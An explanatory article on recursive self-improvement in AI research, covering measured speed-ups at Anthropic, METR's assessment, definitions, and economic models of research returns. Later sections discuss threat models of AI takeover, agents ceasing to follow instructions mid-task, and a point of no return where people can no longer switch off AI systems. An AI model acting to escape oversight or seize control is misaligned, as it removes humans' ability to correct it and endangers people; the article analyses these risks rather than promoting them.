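# Recursive self-improvement of AI research and the argument that real-world impact requires physical grounding

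## Recursive self-improvement and how far it has gone

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system makes lasting improvements to AI systems, including to their ability to make further improvements. For example, a system might find a better way to train AI models, which its developer then uses to build a model that is better still at finding such methods. A chatbot that redrafts its answer before showing it to a user doesn't qualify, because it improves only that answer. Recursive self-improvement was a thought experiment for most of the history of computing. As of late 2026, the leading AI companies use their own models to write most of their code and run many of their experiments, and some publish figures on how much this speeds up their research.

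People who follow the subject disagree about how much this changes outside the companies. Some argue that such a loop, on its own, mostly produces better software and has little effect on the world until someone connects it to factories, laboratories and customers. We call this dependence on the physical world *physical grounding*. Others argue that software already affects the world in so many ways that a loop optimizing for a badly chosen target could do serious harm without being connected to a factory.

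In a 1965 paper, the early computer scientist I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (Good, quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. His argument includes no estimate of how fast this would happen. It also deals only with designing each new machine and takes for granted that the machine can be built and tested.

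### One turn of the loop

In practice, research on AI is a long series of small trials. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new training method, a cleaner dataset or a faster piece of code.
2. An engineer builds the change into an experiment and runs it, usually on a small model, since training a full-size one costs far more.
3. A test scores the result. Often the test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with answers that a computer can check.
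4. The team keeps the change if the score went up and drops it if not.
5. The company trains its next model with the surviving changes, and the new model takes over part of the work in the next turn.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a small version of recursive self-improvement with every release. In the test, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People only set the goal and the checks beforehand. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the starting speed on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the starting speed. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the starting speed.

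A more ambitious trial also had the models propose the ideas. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The second limit seems more important here, because a company trains successors at full size and would not use a discovery that works only on small models.

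Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divide the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble data. Scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing capacity. AI has moved into the engineers' work much faster than into the scientists'. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation at OpenAI, where people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

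There is some evidence that this remaining human part is shrinking too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's choice or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase is more informative than the 64% itself, which does not show that the model has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human had erred.

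### Assistance, automation and acceleration

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate three situations. In AI-assisted research, people direct the work and AI makes them faster. In fully automated research, AI systems carry out every step, including choosing what to work on. In a compounding loop, each generation of AI improves the next one faster than the previous generation improved it.

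Full automation of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to compound. A laboratory with no people in it would advance at a steady pace, or slow down, if each improvement were harder to find than the one before, while a laboratory full of people could speed up every year if each new model saved them more time than the last. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on the availability of chips and on how quickly the easy ideas run out, a question studied in a body of economic models.

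Differing definitions make it harder to judge how far recursive self-improvement has gone. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and writes that "we are not there yet". Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" (research and development) for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which includes much ordinary programming help. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is impressive but still assistance. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

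The experts at the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into two camps, one that expected rapid progress to very high degrees of automation and one that expected a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data might not settle the matter, because each camp can interpret the same evidence to fit its own assumptions about how research works.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at the question so far dates from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing capacity used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).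 METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Since then, the models' AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its older models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later climb, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement is "around twice" for well-specified tasks,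 and the team would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. The team also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. In the terms above, METR was observing assisted research that had become fast enough to noticeably raise the rate of progress.

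Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has very little evidence for this beyond METR's word.

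Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

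### From faster progress to faster researchers

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

If AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, then doubling total growth while compute grows as before requires algorithmic progress to be three times as fast. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 with no extra compute takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get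 harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly 10 times the labour.

These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions. If labour gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half, the range of 4 to 9 falls to about 3 to 5. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which fits, but self-reports vary widely. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI tools but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap suggests that some of the work people do faster with AI has little value.

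The same problem affects counts of code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Claude's share was above 90% in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic called even the factor of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the factor of 8 implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled under every standard economic model Kwa tried, though others at METR disagree.

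Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work Claude leads, rather than how much it does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the steep rise is probably more trustworthy than the exact share.

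### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came to a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans stay involved. According to Decrypt's coverage that month, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

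"End-to-end" matters because a team that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish will barely get its next model sooner by writing code ten times faster. Google's finding and METR's can both be true, since the two companies may use AI differently, and METR's estimate shrank once it counted everyone's models. Google's position is also not entirely settled. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on November 29.

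OpenAI's figures from November lie somewhere in between. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model for users.

### Scores and the outside world

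The best-known measure of progress in this area is METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025. METR timed human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The length refers to the expert's time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a one-hour task. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later, with the length doubling roughly every four months. METR then estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder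 to measure.

AI has improved fastest mostly at work whose answers a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. It cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

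Models also look less capable on real work inside the companies than the curves suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a criticism of the extrapolations more than of METR's measurements, but it shows that performance on benchmarks can differ greatly from performance on everyday work, even in AI research, the field that should suit these models best.

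The gap is presumably wider outside AI research. METR is uncertain how its central estimate relates to broader real-world ability. The figures all describe software: how much of it AI writes, how well AI scores, and how long a programming task it can finish. Anthropic could sustain twice its old research pace for a year without a single new drug reaching a patient. The index would measure the faster pace, but not any effect it had on hospitals or power grids.

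## The argument that software gains need physical production to matter

No single author sets out the whole argument that a self-improving loop matters little without physical grounding, but the parts that different people defend fit together like this:

1. The loop produces software that scores better on the loop's own tests.
2. Large changes in the world come from production, experiments or physical force.
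3. Better software does not supply any of these by itself.
4. So a loop with no connection to the world changes little in it.
5. So such a loop is harmless.

It follows fairly well from the three premises above that a loop unconnected to physical production changes little. Concluding from this that the loop is harmless requires a further assumption, that causing harm takes about as much production as doing good. People rarely state this assumption, and it is probably false.

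### Three meanings of physical grounding

"Grounding" can refer to what the loop consumes, what it learns from or what it can do. Each meaning supports a different conclusion.

| Meaning | What the loop depends on | What follows if the dependence is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, electricity and experiments | The software improves more slowly |
| Feedback | Evidence from real tasks | The software gets better at its tests but not at much else |
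| Output | Factories, laboratories, and people or machines that act | Good software exists for a long time before it changes anything |

A shortage of inputs is mostly a reason to expect delay. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some experts expect AI to speed up its own development but think a bottleneck will prevent an explosive loop, perhaps because computing capacity can't be expanded quickly enough. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers on a paper they cowrote, lists several such bottlenecks, including data, experiments, and the compute for training and running models. The two researchers don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even if one bottleneck proved severe, the loop might still produce the same software a few years later, and the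 delay alone wouldn't make that software safer.

Of the three meanings, feedback matters for the premise about the loop's own tests, and output matters for the premises about production. None of the three is about harm.

### Better scores and better software

AI agents are already good at improving a single measure. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, gives the example of autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments directly on chips to lower a model's test loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts data it hasn't seen). But a lower test loss often doesn't make a model more useful to the people who work with it. The best human researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures at once, which Lambert considers a very different skill from improving one.

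This is one of the frictions behind what Lambert calls "lossy self-improvement". Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to undermine the three assumptions behind the usual story of an intelligence explosion: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency. As a company puts more agents and compute on a problem, more of the work is duplicated or wasted. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

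Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the narrowness to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models by trial and error on automatically checked answers. This training has quickly improved models at code and mathematics, but those gains don't guarantee gains in the other skills that AI research requires.

Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested some of those skills. AI agents were asked to design and run their own studies of research questions taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but did badly at the rest, ignoring feedback and sticking with approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own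 loudspeaker.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research is a better target for automation than this suggests. Like mathematics, Patel says, it has many measures that a computer can check, and gains on those measures tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat the record in machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use these models in many fields. Patel grants that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. Even so, Patel considers it far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

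These examples are good evidence that a narrow test can lead to broad gains, but weaker evidence about an unattended loop, because people chose which of those inventions to scale up and tried them on new problems. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, makes the related point that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a system can't raise by cheating. So the first premise correctly describes how the loop selects software, but it doesn't settle what else that software can do.

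### Production and experiments

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gives the fullest case for the premise that large changes need more than thinking. In his essay *2023*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data and distinguishes it from knowledge. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball himself but would do worse on a modern biology test. He also argues that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not have invented all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe don't follow from first principles.

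Ball also asks the reader to imagine a dry planet that is about to get rain. Ball thinks a superintelligent AI could not use a map of the planet's mountains to predict exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years, because no calculation would give the answer faster than letting the rain fall. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property computational irreducibility. Living cells and economies are complex systems too, so people usually improve models of them by trying things out, which takes time and often money. For this reason Ball has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel.

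The planet shows that intelligence has limits, but most practical goals don't come close to those limits. Someone who wants water in a particular valley can dig a canal without predicting the course of every stream. A reader's comment under Ball's essay makes a similar point about the machines that print the most advanced chips. People build these machines without superhuman foresight, even though they are among the most complicated objects ever made.

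The 2026 essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* focuses more on what happens after a good model exists. It expects models to improve faster, but argues that faster change in the economy also has to wait for courts, regulators, old computer systems and people's habits. When AI has automated 95% of a process, the other 5% can limit how fast the process runs. If the automated part originally took 95% of the time and now takes none, the whole process is only 20 times faster. The essay concedes that new technology can sometimes get around such obstacles, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they found much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but even that took years of trial and negotiation with regulators.

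Its main example is an order to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI agent in charge of research decides it needs 100 times more compute and pays a second agent to build a data centre. The second agent pays a third to mine the silicon, copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor that powers the mining equipment. Trillions of dollars change hands, almost all of it between AIs, and the boom doesn't need consumers to buy anything. The cure still takes time because the agents have to deal with human biology, property rights, the law and people's judgements about acceptable risk.

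The example supports the claim that production is slow, but it weakens the claim that software can't supply it, because software with a budget can hire others to make what it can't make itself. The first agent owns no mine or reactor, but it gets both by sending messages and payments, much as the head of a company does.

The self-improvement loop gets feedback faster in some fields than in others. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares two possible actions by an AI agent. A command that compiles a program returns detailed error messages within milliseconds. Hiring a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory takes vastly longer, and the agent can't learn from the result until it arrives. Quinn observes that many people accept that the present kind of self-improvement could lead to mass white-collar unemployment and devastating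 cyberattacks, yet can't picture it producing advances in robotics or nanotechnology. If the difference in speed is what matters, it is reasonable to hold both views, and one of the earliest large effects could be harmful.

### Why breaking may cost less than building

Suppose a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work. If each part has a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the machine works only about 37% of the time. An attacker needs to disable only one part, so someone who tries all 100, with a 1% chance of disabling each, has a 63% chance of stopping the machine.

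Builders also need other people's agreement. A company with a new drug has to persuade regulators, trial volunteers, doctors and patients, but someone who wants to lock a hospital out of its records doesn't have to persuade any of them. Much of the friction that *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes comes from needing this agreement, so it holds back people who want customers but does little to stop a saboteur. Some of it may help the saboteur, because the old computer systems that make a hospital slow to adopt new software can also be easier to break into. The saboteur can also use equipment the victim has already bought and installed.

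This asymmetry has limits. Hospitals keep backups, and defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. The essay predicts more cyber incidents in the short run and better defences later, as happened with spam and denial-of-service attacks. Some harms also require a lot of physical production. Invading a country requires an army, and making a biological weapon requires laboratory work.

A lasting takeover by AI would depend more on the ability to produce things than on the ability to destroy them, because someone has to keep the power stations and chip factories running afterwards. The reader who criticised Ball's essay agrees. To that reader, takeover seems unlikely as long as AIs can't do every economically important job, including building the machines that print chips, because they couldn't sustain themselves without people. So a lack of factories is a fairly good reason to doubt that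 software alone could rule the world, but a poor reason to doubt that it could do a lot of damage.

### A data centre in five conditions

Each case below involves a hypothetical data centre where AI agents do nothing but improve AI systems, using a fixed stock of chips. The agents start out the same in each case, and only the data centre's outside connections differ.

In the sealed case, the system takes in electricity and gives off heat, and nobody reads its results. All three premises hold, so the loop changes nothing outside and hurts no one. It still needs power from outside, as well as new chips when the old ones wear out. It would also be hard to fund. *Musings* notes that companies have to justify the enormous cost of training over the long run, and selling the results is one of the main ways to do so. A year without harm would not show that the software itself is safe, because it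 could become dangerous as soon as someone ends its isolation.

**If the software can send text only to its staff**, it still can't produce anything by itself, but its readers have laboratories, bank accounts and passwords. Useful ideas would spread slowly, because someone has to test each one. But even this limited access could cause harm. Suppose the agents write a program that passes every test but contains a serious security flaw, and the staff install it in a payment system. Criminals could then empty people's accounts, even though the loop had no factory and nobody in the building meant any harm.

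Once the agents are connected to the internet, they can send commands to other computers and pay strangers to run errands. If wiping a bank's records counts as a large change, the premise that large changes come from production, experiments or physical force is false. If only physical changes count, software can still supply physical force, because some computers control pumps and power stations, and attackers have used such controls to damage equipment.

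When the loop's software is sold as a service, customers try it on their own work and stop paying if it doesn't help. This tests the software in ways the loop didn't design, so the premise that the loop only produces software that scores better on its own tests no longer holds. The customers include companies with factories and laboratories, and their payments can buy more chips. It would be hard to argue that such a loop has little effect on the world, although contracts and regulations still limit how quickly it has that effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to their models, so none of them fits the argument's description of an unconnected loop.

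An AI system that owns a factory can design a product, make it and measure how well it works, so the claim that the self-improvement loop has no production of its own no longer applies. The system still has to wait for materials, construction and permits, and a factory can't copy itself as quickly as a program can.

The claim that the loop is harmless fails first, as soon as staff act on the output they read. The claim that physical production limits the loop lasts longer, since those limits still apply even if the loop has its own factory. This order is a problem for anyone arguing that the loop is safe, because that argument ​depends on the claim that fails first.

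### Denying speed and denying danger

"How long do we have?" can refer to several different dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Slow factories delay the physical effects but not necessarily the point of no return. People could pass that point before everyday life visibly changed, for instance by depending on AI systems they could no longer switch off.

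Most of the sceptics reject the predicted speed of AI progress. Lambert expects roughly linear progress, but also "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Part of the disagreement with more excited writers is over definitions. METR notes that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. The economics writer Noah Smith, who introduces the essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that a slowdown could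 be a good thing, which implies that the loop could do harm.

Patel (2026) describes a recent change of forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because it has improved so quickly at work that a computer can check.

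Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, assumes that substantial automation of AI research is coming soon and asks whether outsiders will notice. Ball's analogy is a person by the road who sees one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but both cars are a blur to the bystander. Faster AI research could look like this to the public, at least early on. In Ball's more dramatic scenario, the second car starts to fly, meaning that automated research changes what kind of technology AI is. The first scenario is close to the claim that recursive self-improvement changes little, but Ball is describing what bystanders perceive, and a change that few people notice may still be large.

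Ball accepts much of the case for physical limits. He thinks that even a superintelligent AI with hostile goals and no safeguards would fail to take over the world, because too many of the practical steps involve money, hidden knowledge and unpredictable systems, and he calls extinction from AI highly unlikely. But he says this argument does not cover most risks from AI, and he expects malicious use to cause deaths and possibly catastrophes.

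*what if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, objects that an AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful to defeat humanity, only better than people at what matters. It compares Ball's case to the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 argument that innovation is too widely spread for a single AI to race ahead of everyone else. According to the reply, that argument was about the speed and distribution of progress, but Ball treats it as a refutation of the danger. This seems right as far as it goes, but the reply's own scenario has a billion robots and puts AI in charge of the military, biological laboratories and critical infrastructure. An isolated loop lacks those connections. One commenter on the reply found it "incredibly not obvious" that anything less than superintelligence could kill everyone.

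*Musings* comes closest to denying that takeoff will be either fast or dangerous. It doubts that the wider economy will grow faster than exponentially this decade, and says "there are no runaway scenarios" as long as AIs follow instructions. That condition doesn't depend on factories or power grids. If the agents in the Alzheimer's example stopped following instructions halfway through, needing steel and permits would slow them down, but they would already have the data centre and the money for more.

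## Chips and experiments inside the loop

A loop that produces only software still depends on the physical world. Every experiment uses chips and electricity, and training a leading model can take a large data centre several months.

How fast the loop can go depends on whether AI researchers can keep finding better software without more chips. Economists study this with a hypothetical *software loop*, which is recursive self-improvement through better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. The real stock is growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But if software progress could accelerate even on a fixed stock, slow chip production wouldn't be enough to prevent that acceleration.

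### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reduces the question in its title to one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

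The threshold is 1 because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers finish the next doubling of software quality sooner than the last only if it takes less than twice as much research.

Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. The first doubling takes two months, and then the chips can run two systems.

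- **If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last**, the two systems have to write 6 papers, which takes them 3 months. Four systems then need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. In this case r is about 0.63.
- **If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers**, the two systems write 3 papers in 1.5 months, and four systems need a little over a month for the next doubling. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and r is about 1.7.

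In theory, the faster loop fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. By the 21st doubling, the systems would have less than five hours to do the research and deploy a better model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could still accelerate even if the eight-month scenario is impossible.

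Long training runs are the most obvious obstacle to such short trips. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, it could cut a two-month training run to about three weeks and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay an explosion more than prevent it, provided that each run can be shorter than the last.

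A loop below the threshold can also be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make the software about 30 times better in under a year, a pace Forethought considers roughly comparable to that of recent AI progress from chips and software together. If r is 3 instead, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

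The evidence for the value of r comes from comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, its central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4 after allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run.

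It then cut this guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a software loop, because researchers made all that historical progress while their supply of chips was growing, which let them run more experiments. Each new size of computer may also have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. This adjustment is a judgement, and it matters more than any of the measurements because it changes acceleration from probable to uncertain.

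### Replacing experiments with thought

The size of the adjustment depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher can catch bugs before a run starts, choose the most informative test and stop a failing run early. Small tests can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some ideas work only at large scale, and testing them requires a large experiment.

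Economists describe this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula with a constant elasticity:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

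F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). If the two inputs have equal weight, this is the square-root rule in Cotra's arithmetic.

The table shows what happens when a company adds researchers but no chips. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

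| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of researchers can double the original effort, because they would mostly be waiting for experiments. With an elasticity of 2, good planning can make up for missing experiments, so adding researchers can increase effort without limit.

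Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on effort, but the ceiling can be high. With the same equal weights, it is 16 times the original effort at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. So a bottleneck could allow an enormous speed-up before eventually stopping the loop.

Whitfill and Wu combine this formula with a rule for how quickly algorithms improve. The quality of the algorithms, A, rises at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

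Take φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is more than 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. The sum here is 1.3, so progress explodes. If σ equals 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of the effort. With equal weights, the sum is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Each discovery would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed staff of humans could cause an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

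### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they looked at how much more compute each company used per employee.

Their basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. Companies responded to cheaper compute by using far more of it per person, as if compute and researchers could easily replace each other.

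The companies might also have needed more compute per person because their models were growing. An experiment close to the size of the best current model needs more compute when that model is larger. The second version therefore replaces the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the economic model doesn't allow negative values. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

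The same 27 observations support either an explosion or a hard limit, depending on whether the analysis accounts for the size of training runs. The basic version, which doesn't, has better data behind it. But if it were correct, accounting for size shouldn't have reversed the result.

The version with experiments has its own serious problem, which is that companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu started from a news report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest.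 The two figures may define training differently, but the split is clearly uncertain even for the best-documented year.

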